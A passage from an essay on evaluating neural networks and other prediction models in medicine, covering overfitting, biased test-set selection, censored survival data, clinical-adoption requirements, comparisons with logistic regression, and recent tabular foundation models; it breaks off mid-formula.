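Because the weight of 40 is so large, each hidden unit behaves almost like a switch. The first turns on at 2.2 cm and raises the risk, and the second turns on at 2.6 cm and reverses most of that increase. The middle column below shows the resulting predictions. The right-hand column shows those of the same network with gentler slopes, where 2 replaces 40 and the constants shrink in proportion.

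| Tumour diameter | Risk with weights of 40 | Risk with weights of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cm | 12% | 20% |
| 2.0 cm | 12% | 29% |
| 2.4 cm | 95% | 35% |
| 2.8 cm | 27% | 37% |

In the middle column, a patient's risk falls from 95% to 27% because the tumour is 4 mm larger. No doctor would believe this, but training could easily produce it. If the training set included three patients with tumours of about 2.4 cm, and all three died, the network could reduce its error by raising its risk estimate only in that narrow range. Its accuracy on the training patients would then look excellent.

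A plain logistic regression on diameter cannot produce a false peak like this, because its curve only rises or only falls. It would also miss a real peak. With one input, anyone can plot the curve and see that something is wrong, but a network with 20 inputs has too many dimensions to plot, so false peaks are hard to find.

### Choosing the winner on the test set

Testing a model on held-out patients exposes overfitting only if researchers don't use those patients' data until the model is final. They have to decide how many hidden units to use, how long to train and which random starting weights to keep, and it is tempting to try several versions and publish the one that does best on the test set.

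Suppose that a researcher trains ten networks, each with a long-run accuracy of 80%, and tests them on the same 50 patients. By luck, some will score above 80% and some below. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. If the researcher reports that score, the next hospital to use the network can still expect only about 80%. In practice, networks trained on the same data tend to get the same patients wrong, so the best score usually overstates accuracy by less than this.

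The remedy is to use three groups of patients. The researcher trains the networks on one group, picks the best network on another, and measures its accuracy on a third, unused group. When there are too few patients for that, the researcher can use cross-validation, dividing the patients into, say, ten groups, training on nine, testing on the one left out, and repeating until every group has served as the test. The researcher has to choose the network afresh within each round, or the measured accuracy will again be inflated.

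Even an untouched test set is of little use if it is tiny. Ahmed describes a 2002 study in which Selaru and colleagues trained a network to distinguish ordinary colon tumours from those linked to inflammatory bowel disease. Surgeons can often treat the ordinary kind by removing a polyp, but the other kind requires removing most of the colon. The team measured the activity of 8,064 genetic sequences, selected 1,192 that differed between the two kinds, and trained the network on 27 tumours. When they tested it on the remaining 12, it classified all of them correctly.

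The network classified all 12 test tumours correctly, but the exact 95% interval for its accuracy, calculated as for Baxt's 1991 network, runs from 74% to 100%. Nine of the 12 tumours were of the ordinary kind, so labelling every tumour ordinary would have been 75% accurate. The network also had well over a thousand weights but only 27 training tumours. Ahmed's account suggests that the team used all 39 tumours to pick the 1,192 sequences. If so, the network was built partly with data from the tumours used to test it.

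### Unequal comparisons

The same study shows what the Freiburg group meant by an inadequate competitor. Selaru and colleagues compared the network with cluster analysis, which sorts samples by similarity without using their diagnoses. The network had learned from 27 diagnoses, so its better performance is unsurprising. Once the team had cut the list to 97 sequences, cluster analysis could also separate the two kinds of tumour.

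More often, studies compared the network with the plainest logistic regression, which has one term for each variable. In the example of the 70-year-old with chest pain, adding one term made such a regression match the network exactly. According to Ahmed, a fair comparison needs methods of similar flexibility. These include logistic regression with squared terms and products of variables, generalised additive models (which fit a smooth curve for each variable), and decision trees. If a network beats only the plainest regression, researchers learn that the data contain curves or interactions, but not that finding them requires a network.

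Researchers also treated small differences in accuracy as evidence that one model was better. Suppose a network misclassifies 15 of 100 test patients and a regression misclassifies 20. If both misclassify the same 10 patients, the network alone misclassifies 5 and the regression alone misclassifies 10. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 30% of the time. A careful author would not conclude that either model was better, and many published comparisons were not much larger than this one.

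### Patients who are still alive

Baxt could find out whether each patient had had a heart attack, but a researcher predicting five-year cancer survival will always have some patients who joined the study only two years ago or who moved away. Statisticians call these patients censored. They were alive at last contact, but the researcher doesn't know whether they survive the full five years.

Take 100 invented patients. Twenty die in the first two years. Another 30 have been followed for exactly two years and are still alive. Of the remaining 50, 20 die before the five years are up and 30 survive. The usual calculation takes each period in turn:

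chance of surviving two years = 80 / 100 = 0.80

chance of then surviving to five years = 30 / 50 = 0.60

chance of surviving all five years = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The risk of death is therefore 52%. To train an ordinary classification network, researchers need to know whether each patient died, but here the outcome of 30 is unknown. Some researchers left such patients out, which Ahmed notes leads to bias. In this example, that would give 40 deaths among 70 patients, or 57%, while counting the 30 as survivors would give 40%. A network trained on either version learns the wrong risks, and testing it on data prepared the same way will not reveal the error.

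Other researchers split the follow-up into intervals and gave the network each interval's number as an extra input. But the third interval is number 3 whether it lasts a month or a year, so the estimated chance of surviving did not depend on how long the intervals were. Ripley and Ripley (2001), in *Neural networks as statistical methods in survival analysis*, reviewed the many ways people had applied classification networks to survival data and pointed out "their many flaws". Cox regression, the standard statistical model for survival times, had dealt with censored patients since the 1970s, so some of the networks handled these patients worse than an existing method did.

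### Audits beyond cancer

Computer scientists often evaluated neural networks poorly too. *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1994) reviewed all 113 articles on learning algorithms in recent issues of two leading neural network journals. Of these, 70% did not test their algorithm on any real data, and 34% did not compare it with any existing algorithm. Prechelt considered it a very modest standard to use at least two problems with real or realistic data and compare the algorithm with at least one other method, but 82% of the articles did not meet it.

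Prechelt counted test problems and competing methods because a count leaves little room for opinion. An evaluation with a high count could still be poor, so the share of poor evaluations may have been higher than 82%. The articles show what testing the inventors of these methods considered adequate, and doctors who borrowed a network from these journals would have learned little there about how to test it. The articles do not directly show that medical studies were bad, because they were about new training methods, not patients.

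Medical studies had similar problems. A 2002 search of Medline found only about 12.5% of the studies adequate. *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making*, a 2013 review, used the Freiburg group's list to examine networks for breast cancer. Most studies had not used an independent test set, and many had not used cross-validation either, so most of the reported error rates were far too low. Many also used a very large number of hidden units for the amount of training data.

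### The reply from the network side

Neural network specialists had a good answer to some of this criticism, because they already knew how to prevent overfitting. The simplest method is early stopping. Training starts with small random weights, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so the network at first behaves much like a plain regression. It becomes more nonlinear as the weights grow. The error on the training patients keeps falling, but the error on a separate group of patients falls and then rises, and the researcher stops training where that second error is lowest. A network with 221 weights that stops early may have used only a small part of its flexibility. This probably helps explain why some networks that seemed to have too many weights still worked on new patients.

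Weight decay penalises large weights directly. In the tumour example, the two weights of 40 add 40² + 40² = 3,200 to the sum of squares, while two weights of 2 add 8. Training therefore gives a result closer to the right-hand column of the table, unless the narrow peak at 2.4 cm greatly reduces the error.

Bayesian training gives a reason for the same penalty. Before seeing any patients, the researcher assumes that small weights are more likely than large ones, with a probability proportional to exp(−λ × the sum of the squared weights). The cross-entropy E, added up over all patients, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to what actually happened. Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities, so that:

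probability of the weights, given the data ∝ exp(−E) × exp(−λ × the sum of the squared weights)

The most probable weights are those that minimise E + λ × (the sum of the squared weights), the same quantity that weight decay minimises. A full Bayesian analysis averages the predictions of many plausible networks instead of relying on one. If three equally plausible networks put the risk for a 2.4 cm tumour at 95%, 30% and 25%, the average is 50%, and the doctor should be careful with that figure because the networks disagree.

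Researchers also corrected how neural networks handled survival times. In *Non-linear survival analysis using neural networks*, Ripley, Harris and Tarassenko described networks that include the traditional regression models as special cases and become more flexible only when cross-validation shows a benefit. The Freiburg group would probably have had little to object to in this approach.

In *Knowledge Processing and Decision Support Systems*, a commentary on the Freiburg review, Cooper (2002) made the best case for neural networks. Cooper wrote that network specialists by then mostly knew about these problems and were avoiding them, while clinical researchers applying the methods lagged behind. Nearly all of the warnings also applied to other prediction models, and Cooper doubted that people were building or testing logistic regressions any better.

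Cooper was right that these faults were not unique to networks. Simon and Altman asked for ten events per variable in ordinary studies of prognostic factors, and the regression in the table above also fails that rule. But the same carelessness does more damage to a network. A researcher with 35 sick patients who ignores every precaution will get a poor regression with 21 weights and very likely a worse network with 221. Methods against overfitting do not help the published studies that failed to use them. Each method also has a setting, such as when to stop training or how large to make λ, and anyone who chooses it using the test set repeats the old mistake.

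The statisticians' case is sound criticism of the cancer studies of the 1990s but less convincing as a criticism of neural networks themselves. It also has limited force against Baxt's prospective studies, which tested finished networks on consecutive new patients.

### The same mistakes in newer models

Cooper hoped that nobody would have to write a similar paper in ten years about the next fashionable method. Twenty years later, Kantidakis (2022), in *Neural networks for survival prediction in medicine using prognostic factors*, reviewed 24 studies published between 1990 and August 2021 and found many of the problems on the Freiburg list again. Reporting was poor, and more than half of the studies neglected calibration. Researchers had often put too little work into the Cox regressions they compared their networks with, and some made exaggerated claims for the networks. *Risk of bias of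 prognostic models developed using machine learning* covered 62 studies of cancer prognosis, of which 48 only developed a model and just 14 also tested one on patients from elsewhere.

Reviewers now have a standard way of looking for these faults. PROBAST, a checklist from 2019, covers a study's patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers check, for example, whether enough patients had the outcome and whether the researchers dealt properly with censored patients, measured calibration and allowed for overfitting. In 2025 Karel Moons and colleagues published an updated version, PROBAST+AI, for both regression and AI models. It separates the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation, because a model's test can be sound or misleading regardless of how well the model was built.

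## The clinical evaluators' case: accuracy is not enough

Doctors may not use a network even if it passes every statistical test. The British researchers Jeremy Wyatt and Douglas Altman thought doctors were often right not to use such models. Wyatt worked on medical computing at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and Altman was the medical statistician who had helped to popularise the rule of ten events per variable. Wyatt and Altman (1995) pointed out in *Prognostic models*, a commentary for the *BMJ*, that researchers published hundreds of prediction models a year but doctors routinely used very few of them for difficult decisions. The exceptions included the Glasgow coma scale, which grades how deeply unconscious a patient is, and APACHE III, which predicts deaths in intensive care.

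Wyatt and Altman defined a prognostic model as any tool that combines two or more facts about a patient to predict an outcome, so their argument covers point scores, regressions and neural networks. Studies contradicted two excuses that some doctors might give for not using prognostic models, that they never make predictions and that they predict better than any formula. Some models predicted events of no clinical relevance or gave the answer too late to act on, which suggested that their developers only wanted a publication. Wyatt and Altman thought doctors didn't use the other models because they lacked credibility and evidence.

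### The four requirements

Clinical credibility comes first, because doctors will not act on a prediction they don't believe, however good the statistics. The developers should have tried every clinically relevant fact as an input, such as smoking in a model of heart attacks. Doctors must be able to collect the inputs reliably, cheaply and in time, above all for the patients they are most unsure about. The model should avoid arbitrary cut-offs, since a melanoma 3.9 mm thick is hardly less dangerous than one of 4 mm. Doctors should be able to work out the prediction easily, so Wyatt and Altman expected a decision tree printed on paper to get more use than a model that needs a computer.

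They also wanted doctors to be able to see how a model works, so they considered neural networks less suitable for clinical use. Part of the reason was legal. They argued that if a patient sued, a court would treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary" (a professional who had weighed the advice) only if the doctor could understand the model.

The second requirement is accuracy. A model should predict at least as well as the doctors who would use it, with few missed cases and few false alarms, on patients whose data were not used to build it. The test set should include five to ten patients with the outcome for every input to the model. The model must also be well calibrated. Wyatt and Altman knew of few models that had met both standards.

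The third requirement is generality, which calls for external validation. Researchers must also define every input. Even age is ambiguous, because it could mean age at the first symptom, at diagnosis or on the day of the prediction. Researchers should enroll patients prospectively, under a written protocol, instead of relying on an old database with its biases.

The last requirement, effectiveness, rests on a comparison with drugs. Nobody prescribes a drug routinely because it worked in a test tube, and a model's accuracy is only test-tube evidence. Wyatt and Altman wanted controlled trials that measure what doctors do, or what happens to patients, with and without the predictions. They considered these as necessary as the large randomised trials that drugs go through. Such a trial has to guard against three biases:

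- the checklist effect, where doctors improve because they fill in a form, as they seemed to in Leeds
- the Hawthorne effect, where people work differently because someone is studying them
- contamination, where doctors learn from the model and then treat the comparison patients better as well.

The comparison with drugs is good but inexact. Unlike a drug, which acts on the body, a model can help a patient only by changing what a doctor does, so the results of a trial in one hospital may not hold in another. This makes trials harder to interpret, but it also makes accuracy an even weaker substitute for them.

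Since few models had met these standards, Wyatt and Altman suggested that poor uptake might simply reflect "healthy scepticism of undocumented new technology".

### How neural networks scored

Wyatt applied this thinking to neural networks in an editorial that the *Lancet* printed during its 1995 series on them. Dybowski and Gant quote its main evidence. StatLog, a large European project, had tested the accuracy that advocates claimed as the chief advantage of networks. It ran 5 neural methods and 19 statistical or decision-tree methods on 22 data sets. A neural method came first on only one set, of DNA sequences. Traditional statistical methods came first on 15, including all three medical sets.

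If all 24 methods had been equally good, the neural ones should have won four or five times, so one win is a poor result. But counting wins gives no credit for coming a close second, and the StatLog researchers judged that networks, used with care, gave the best or nearly the best predictions in almost all cases. Both readings fit the data. Even on the more favorable one, a network that only matches regression has no extra accuracy to make up for being harder to understand and calibrate.

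In 1990 Wyatt and Hart drew on a study of neural networks to discuss how to evaluate "black boxes" as medical decision aids. In the closing chapter of Dybowski and Gant's 2001 book, Wyatt, Vanya Gant and the lawyer Susan Rodway reported a search for networks in actual use. They found 3,101 articles on neural networks in Medline from January 1993 to March 2000, of which Medline classed 61 as clinical trials. All 61 used retrospective data, and they found no sign in the abstracts that anyone had given a network's output to a clinician to guide care. They acknowledged that a search like this misses many trials, but another review had found 68 randomised trials of other kinds of decision support since 1976, so trials of medical software were clearly possible. The only network they knew of that had entered patient care was PAPNET, which was used for cervical smears.

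The chapter also contains a scorecard of 14 tests, based on the 1995 requirements with ease of development added. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt passed networks on two tests, distinguishing patients with the outcome from those without it and learning from experience, marked two as uncertain, and failed networks on the other ten. Failing them on calibration seems too severe. Training with cross-entropy loss pushes a network's outputs towards the true probabilities, as it does in logistic regression, so poor calibration usually results from overfitting or a change in the patient population.

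Their more useful point is that the standard should rise with the stakes. They thought a prediction within 50% either way was accurate enough for planning health services. A model that guides a low-risk test or treatment for one patient needs reasonable calibration and must recognise unusual cases. A model that guides high-risk choices must meet all the requirements for lower-stakes uses and also have excellent calibration and discrimination.

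### What a chest-pain network would have to show

A network might take 20 findings from the history, the examination and the ECG and give the probability of a heart attack. A hospital might want to use it to help decide who can go home, which is a high-risk choice.

To establish credibility, the developers would publish the full list of findings they had tried. They would also have two doctors examine the same 100 patients separately and compare their forms. If the doctors often disagreed about, say, whether the pain spread to the arm, the developers would have to define that finding better or drop it. They would also time how long the form took, to check that the answer arrived before the doctor had to decide.

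The rule of five to ten cases per input means that testing the accuracy of a network with 20 inputs requires 100 to 200 infarctions. If 7% of patients have one, as in Baxt and Skora's study, the hospital would need to test about 1,400 to 2,900 people. Baxt's largest test did not meet this standard, because it had 128 infarctions for 40 inputs. But the rule is somewhat arbitrary for a test set, because the precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of infarctions, not the number of inputs. If the network found 192 of 200 infarctions, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 92% to 98%. The hospital would also need to check the patients to whom the network gives less than a 2% chance of infarction, because it would send them home.

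Generality would take a second hospital, with its own doctors filling in the form, and a repeat some years later.

Effectiveness is by far the most expensive. Suppose that doctors now send home 4% of patients with infarctions and that the network would halve this. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level of significance, each group in a trial needs roughly this many patients with infarctions:

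n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 1,140 patients with infarctions per group. If 7% of patients with chest pain have infarctions, the trial would need about 32,500 patients with chest pain in total. A trial of unnecessary admissions would need far fewer. If the network cut admissions among patients without infarctions from 60% to 50%, the same formula gives 385 per group, or about 830 patients with chest pain in total. Randomising whole hospitals to avoid contamination would increase both totals.

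Even a perfect network might fail such a trial. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, describes the field trial of ACORN, an expert system that advised on chest pain in an emergency department. The main cause of the considerable delays and mistakes there was a shortage of beds in the cardiac care unit, and ACORN hardly helped. Wyatt therefore wanted developers to study doctors' existing decisions before building anything, to find out which errors they make and why. He also doubted that doctors most needed help with diagnosis. When researchers gave physicians online access to Medline, only 6% of the physicians' searches concerned diagnosis, while 41% concerned the choice of treatment.

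### The rival explanation: good tools in bad circumstances

Many of the people who built these programs had a different explanation for why they went unused. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, explains why the team never put the program on the wards. The team expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. The team also did not think most physicians felt they needed help choosing antibiotics.

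The Stanford group then designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around the routine of a cancer clinic. Doctors there already filled in a paper flow sheet for each patient on an experimental course of chemotherapy. ONCOCIN put the sheet on a screen, worked out a treatment while the doctor entered the data, and printed the notes for the chart. Each visit took five to seven minutes at the terminal, replacing paperwork the doctor already had to do. The clinic began limited use of the program in May 1981. A program that fits doctors' work can get into clinical use, as ONCOCIN did, although this was a single clinic with the developers nearby.

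Most programs did not fit so well. Baxt's networks needed 20 to 40 inputs, and the Leeds program took five minutes per patient, which could add up to 100 minutes a day. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (2014) cites two teams of developers who considered data entry time the most limiting factor.

In *The coming of age of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Patel, Shortliffe and colleagues, 2008), Vimla Patel argued that many health information systems fail, mainly because nobody has thought systematically about the people who will use them rather than because the technology is flawed. Shortliffe complained in the same paper that many leaders still regarded spending on computing as discretionary. Dayhoff and DeLeo were more hopeful in *Artificial neural networks* (2001). They believed researchers could overcome obstacles such as the need for larger databases and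 multidisciplinary teams.

Gant, Rodway and Wyatt also saw legal obstacles to using neural networks. A British doctor who makes a mistake has a defence if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same. No comparable group exists for a network trained for one task, so they expected courts to allow it no such leeway. It was also unclear whether an injured patient could sue the manufacturer under the law on defective products, which covered hardware but, in their view, not software alone. No professional body supervised networks as the Royal College of Pathologists supervises pathologists, and they saw no way forward until some regulator did.

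The rival account is weakest in assuming that the tools were good. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2017) describes Berner and colleagues' test of leading general diagnostic programs. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the programs' lists in only 52% to 71% of cases. Experts considered just 19% to 37% of the suggestions reasonable, so a doctor who had typed in a whole case got back mostly diagnoses not worth pursuing. However, these programs covered much of medicine, and the result does not apply to a network for one disease, such as Baxt's.

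### What electronic records have changed

Electronic records have removed some of the typing. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006) explains that clinicians used reminder systems often and without effort when these were built into the record, while diagnostic programs such as QMR and ILIAD stood alone and needed lengthy data entry. The rheumatology review found only one team that reported using its diagnostic program in the clinic, and that program was part of the clinic's information system.

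But the change has been slow and partial. In 2008 Peter Szolovits, one of Patel's co-authors, still routinely saw nurses and technicians copying data from one system to another, and noted that records sometimes got even the patient's main complaint wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017) still lists poor integration with records among the possible reasons for low uptake. A record can supply a chest-pain network with the patient's age and blood results, but somebody still has to ask where the pain spreads and write down the answer. Electronic records also don't settle who pays for the software or who is liable when it is wrong.

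### How to tell the two explanations apart

The explanations overlap, because Wyatt and Altman also wanted inputs that are easy to collect and predictions that are easy to calculate. Both sides would expect doctors to ignore a slow, awkward program. They would disagree about an accurate model that takes no effort to use but has not been tested in a trial. We would expect doctors to start using it if circumstances had been the obstacle, but to keep ignoring it if they had been waiting for evidence.

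Two cases suggest that a tool's adoption depends on the circumstances of its use as well as its accuracy. The Leeds program was developed and tested for decades, yet *Decision tools in health care* (2006) describes it as "scarcely used today". By contrast, Shortliffe notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2019) that in much of the world a computer now writes the first report on an ECG and a cardiologist checks it. The tracing is already in the machine, so nobody has to type in findings. Neither case is conclusive, since researchers never fully separated the benefit of the Leeds program from that of its data-collection form, and doctors can check an ECG report against the tracing themselves.

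A proper test would randomly assign hospitals to use one finished model either inside the electronic record or as a separate program. Half the hospitals in each group would also receive the results of a trial showing that the model helps patients. Researchers would then count how often doctors consulted the model and acted on it. A large difference between the built-in and separate versions would support the developers' account, and a large difference between hospitals that did and did not receive the trial results would support Wyatt and Altman's.

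Such an experiment would explain what doctors do, but the evaluators' argument is also about what doctors ought to do. A harmful model can spread as easily as a helpful one if it is convenient. Shortliffe, whose team had blamed terminals and typing for MYCIN's fate, came to hold much the same view on trials. In 2019 he urged the makers of medical AI to help fund trials by independent groups, as drug companies do.

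## Did neural networks predict better than regression?

Supporters of neural networks expected them to predict better than logistic regression, because a hidden layer can find curved relationships and interactions that nobody has specified. The Freiburg group suspected that much of the reported advantage came from badly run studies. By 2001, enough researchers had tried both methods on the same patients for a reviewer to count how often each predicted better.

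### A count of 28 comparisons

A review published that year covered 28 comparisons, each with more than 200 patients:

| | Network better | Similar | Regression better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 studies | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| The 8 with over 5,000 patients | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| The other 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Neural networks had 10 of the 14 clear wins and regression had 4, but this is only weak evidence that networks predict better. If each win were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time.

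The second row is more informative, because all ten of the networks' wins came from the smaller studies. If the networks had won because they were more flexible, we would expect their wins to come mostly from the larger studies, since a network has more weights to estimate than a regression and so needs more data.

Chance, on the other hand, produces its biggest differences in small studies. Suppose that a network and a regression are equally accurate, and that for 15% of patients one of them is right and the other wrong. The measured difference in accuracy between them will then vary from study to study with a standard deviation of:

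√(0.15 / n), where n is the number of test patients

This is 3.9 percentage points with 100 test patients and 0.9 points with 2,000. Suppose researchers publish a comparison only if the network is at least 3 points ahead. Chance alone would produce such a lead about one time in four with 100 test patients, and about once in 3,400 attempts with 2,000. Journals would then contain many small studies in which networks won and hardly any large ones.

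The reviewers found some signs of publication bias. The errors on the Freiburg list, such as choosing the best network on the test set, also inflate results most when there are few patients. But the pattern may also reflect differences in the data. Very large data sets often come from registries that record only a few routine facts, while a small study may collect richer data with more for a network to find. Eight large studies are too few to rule this out. The reviewers thought that neither method predicted as well as doctors needed, and recommended using both rather than replacing regression with networks.

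### Two studies of cancer data

Two studies from the 1990s help to explain the ties. In *Comparing the prediction accuracy of artificial neural networks and other statistical models*, Burke, Rosen and Goodman (1994) predicted whether women with breast cancer would die of it within five years. The American College of Surgeons had asked hospitals for the first 25 cases each had seen in 1983. Burke and colleagues trained their models on 54 variables from 3,100 patients, held out another 2,069, and tested the models on 3,102 more.

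The usual staging system, which relies on tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes, had an AUC of 0.720. Logistic regression that modelled the effect of age as a curve reached 0.776. The five neural networks ranged from 0.738 to 0.784, and three of them scored lower than the regression. Regression improved on the staging system by 0.056, seven times the 0.008 by which the best network improved on regression.

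This was a fairly good test. The winning network had only 5 hidden units and 281 weights, or 11 training patients per weight. Its competitor was better than the plainest regression. Burke and colleagues left out patients whom doctors lost track of before five years, which biases the predicted risks, but this affected every model alike.

Burke and colleagues had not expected to beat regression. The hospitals had recorded these variables because earlier studies had found them significant in linear models. If every variable has a straight-line effect on the log-odds and none of them interact, no method can improve on logistic regression. Burke and colleagues hoped that future markers of cancer would have nonlinear or interacting effects, but their study couldn't show whether the networks would detect such effects.

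Plate, Bert and colleagues (1996), in *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, used questionnaires about smoking, drinking and work from 15,463 cancer patients in British Columbia. They excluded 5,901 patients who had not fully answered the questions on tobacco or alcohol, because neural networks had no simple way of handling missing data. They then predicted each of 28 types of cancer separately from age and up to 26 facts about tobacco and alcohol use, with patients whose cancers were not linked to smoking as the comparison group.

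Plate and colleagues measured how much each model reduced the prediction error on 3,195 test patients, compared with giving everyone the average risk. The error was the deviance, twice the cross-entropy summed over the patients. A regression that used little more than age and years of cigarette smoking reduced it by 7.1%. The best model, a committee of 18 Bayesian networks, reduced it by 8.3%. The committee's lead was small but consistent. For 21 of the 28 cancers, it beat a regression that could use all the variables, and a split that uneven would have a 1.25% probability if the two were equally good.

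Ordinary networks with no safeguard against overfitting did worse than assigning every patient the average risk. Choosing the number of hidden units by cross-validation helped, but these networks still predicted worse than the regression on age and years of smoking. The Freiburg warnings about overfitting applied here, even with more than 6,000 patients for modelling.

Next, the team invented six cancers and assigned them to the same people. Each had a pattern that an ordinary regression would miss. In four, the risk jumped once weekly beer drinking passed a threshold, and in the other two it depended on an interaction that affected only 482 people. The committee of networks detected these patterns and predicted about as well as a regression given the correct terms. The ordinary regressions did considerably worse.

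Since the networks could find complex effects planted in this kind of data, their tiny advantage on the real cancers suggests that the real data contained few strong ones. The networks could still have missed weaker or rarer effects. Plate and colleagues suggested using a network to check whether a simple model has missed anything important, which seems to me a better role than replacing the regression.

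### Why there was little left to find

Burke's explanation probably applies to much of clinical medicine. Doctors tend to record facts that have proved useful on their own, and many of those facts, such as a tumour's stage or "ECG shows infarction", already combine several observations. Because the doctor has done some of the complicated work before the data reach a model, the outcome often depends on something close to a sum of the recorded facts.

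AUC can also miss an interaction. In the invented example of the four 70-year-olds, the plain regression was badly wrong about the sickest patient but ranked the four patients in the same order as the network did, so the two models would have the same AUC within this group. Two models with the same AUC are therefore not necessarily equally useful. The deviance would detect this kind of error, so the small gains in the British Columbia data are more convincing than another tie in AUC would be.

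Baxt's chest-pain results are the main exception. His networks clearly beat a linear network in 1993 and a logistic regression in 2002. Perhaps findings interact more strongly in diagnosing a heart attack in progress than in forecasting survival. But both comparisons came from Baxt's own group, and an outside group would need to repeat them with a regression that included nonlinear terms and interactions.

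### The same question in 2019

By the late 2010s, neural networks were among several methods called machine learning. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared these methods with logistic regression. Neural networks were used in 26 of the studies, and 22 of those used a single hidden layer, as in the 1990s. The typical study had 1,250 patients and 19 possible predictors.

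The reviewers extracted 282 comparisons of AUC and checked each for five possible sources of bias. They asked whether the researchers had tested both models properly, offered them the same predictors, selected and prepared variables in the same way, and treated rare outcomes alike. They then compared the models on a logit scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which spreads out values near 1:

| Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning (logit scale) | If regression has an AUC of 0.75, machine learning has |
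|---|---|---|
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

The newer methods outperformed regression only in the comparisons that might have been unfair. In the rest, they showed no advantage even though the regressions were mostly basic. Only seven of the 71 studies had looked for nonlinear effects. However, the interval in the first row includes a modest benefit, and 79% of the studies did not address calibration.

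Christodoulou and colleagues suggested that noise may affect whether machine learning predicts better than regression. Machine learning works well on problems such as handwriting recognition, where the input contains almost all of the answer. Whether a patient returns to hospital within a month, however, depends on many things that nobody has recorded.

### Networks pretrained on millions of tables

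More recent reviews and studies often report the same near-ties. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 and machine learning models 0.81. The machine learning results varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98 compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for regression, probably because many of the machine learning models were trained on small data sets.

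But a newer kind of neural network, the tabular foundation model, bears directly on the old problem of too many weights and too few patients. Its developers train this large network in advance, usually on millions of simulated tables. A hospital then gives it a table of past patients with known outcomes, and it predicts a new patient's risk without adjusting any of its weights. Because it has already learned what patterns in tables tend to look like, it doesn't have to learn everything from 200 patients.

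*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three tabular foundation models with a penalised logistic regression. Ebrahim simulated the patients, so every patient's true risk was known, and registered the rules for judging the results before the main run in October 2026. The 48 main scenarios differed in the number of patients, how common the outcome was, and the shape of the relationship between the predictors and the risk. The regression's assumptions were wrong for three of the four shapes.

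The main model, TabPFN-3.5, came closer to the true risks than the regression in only 4 of the 48 scenarios, all in the hardest setting, with 200 patients of whom about six had the outcome. In the other 44, the two were equivalent within a margin set in advance. With 3,000 patients, TabPFN-3.5 had no clear advantage, even when the simulated disease included nonlinear effects or interactions.

The margins were so wide that, in 12 scenarios, even a perfect model that reported each patient's true risk counted as at best equivalent to the regression. But this also shows how little room there was for improvement. When 10% of patients had the outcome, the true risks had an AUC of only 0.80, which no model could be expected to beat.

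Ebrahim also ran 1,000 randomly drawn designs with up to 30 predictors, and the networks did better in these. Each foundation model outperformed the regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of the designs, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and was never worse by that much. So pretrained networks seem to have a real advantage in small samples. This resembles the pattern from 2001, but selective publication cannot explain Ebrahim's result, because every design was reported. More likely, pretraining supplies some of the information that a small sample lacks.

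These models may not need to be very deep, either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), Cannistraci and Vogt replaced half of the main processing layers in each of eight models with a single linear map. Across 171 data sets, the median loss in AUC was at most 0.002. After losing half its layers, one model, TabFM, still beat carefully tuned boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. When the researchers kept only one layer, the average loss across six of the models was largest on a data set whose answers follow a logical rule, and few diseases follow such a rule.

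Hospital records contain a sequence of events that is lost in a simple table. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared three approaches to predicting eight outcomes, including long hospital stays and new diagnoses of pancreatic cancer. The first counted how often each type of diagnosis and drug appeared in the past year and before that, and gave the counts to boosted trees or to a tabular foundation model. The second used a network pretrained on sequences of medical events. In the third, a large language model summarised the record and a second model made a prediction from the summary.

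At each patient's earliest prediction point, models using the counts had the highest AUC for five outcomes, the language models for three, and the sequence network for none. One of the two models that used the counts was itself a neural network, so the result does not clearly show that neural networks did worse. The language models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the result about the much stronger models of late 2026.

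### Early-warning scores on hospital wards

Hospitals face this choice when they decide how to spot patients who are getting worse. Many use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for vital signs such as blood pressure and temperature. A nurse can work it out without a computer.

*Complex models, marginal benefits* (2025) compared NEWS with boosted trees on about 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. The trees also had laboratory results, age, sex and medical history. They predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS. To see what the difference was worth, the Danish team calculated the net benefit:

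net benefit = (deaths correctly flagged / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

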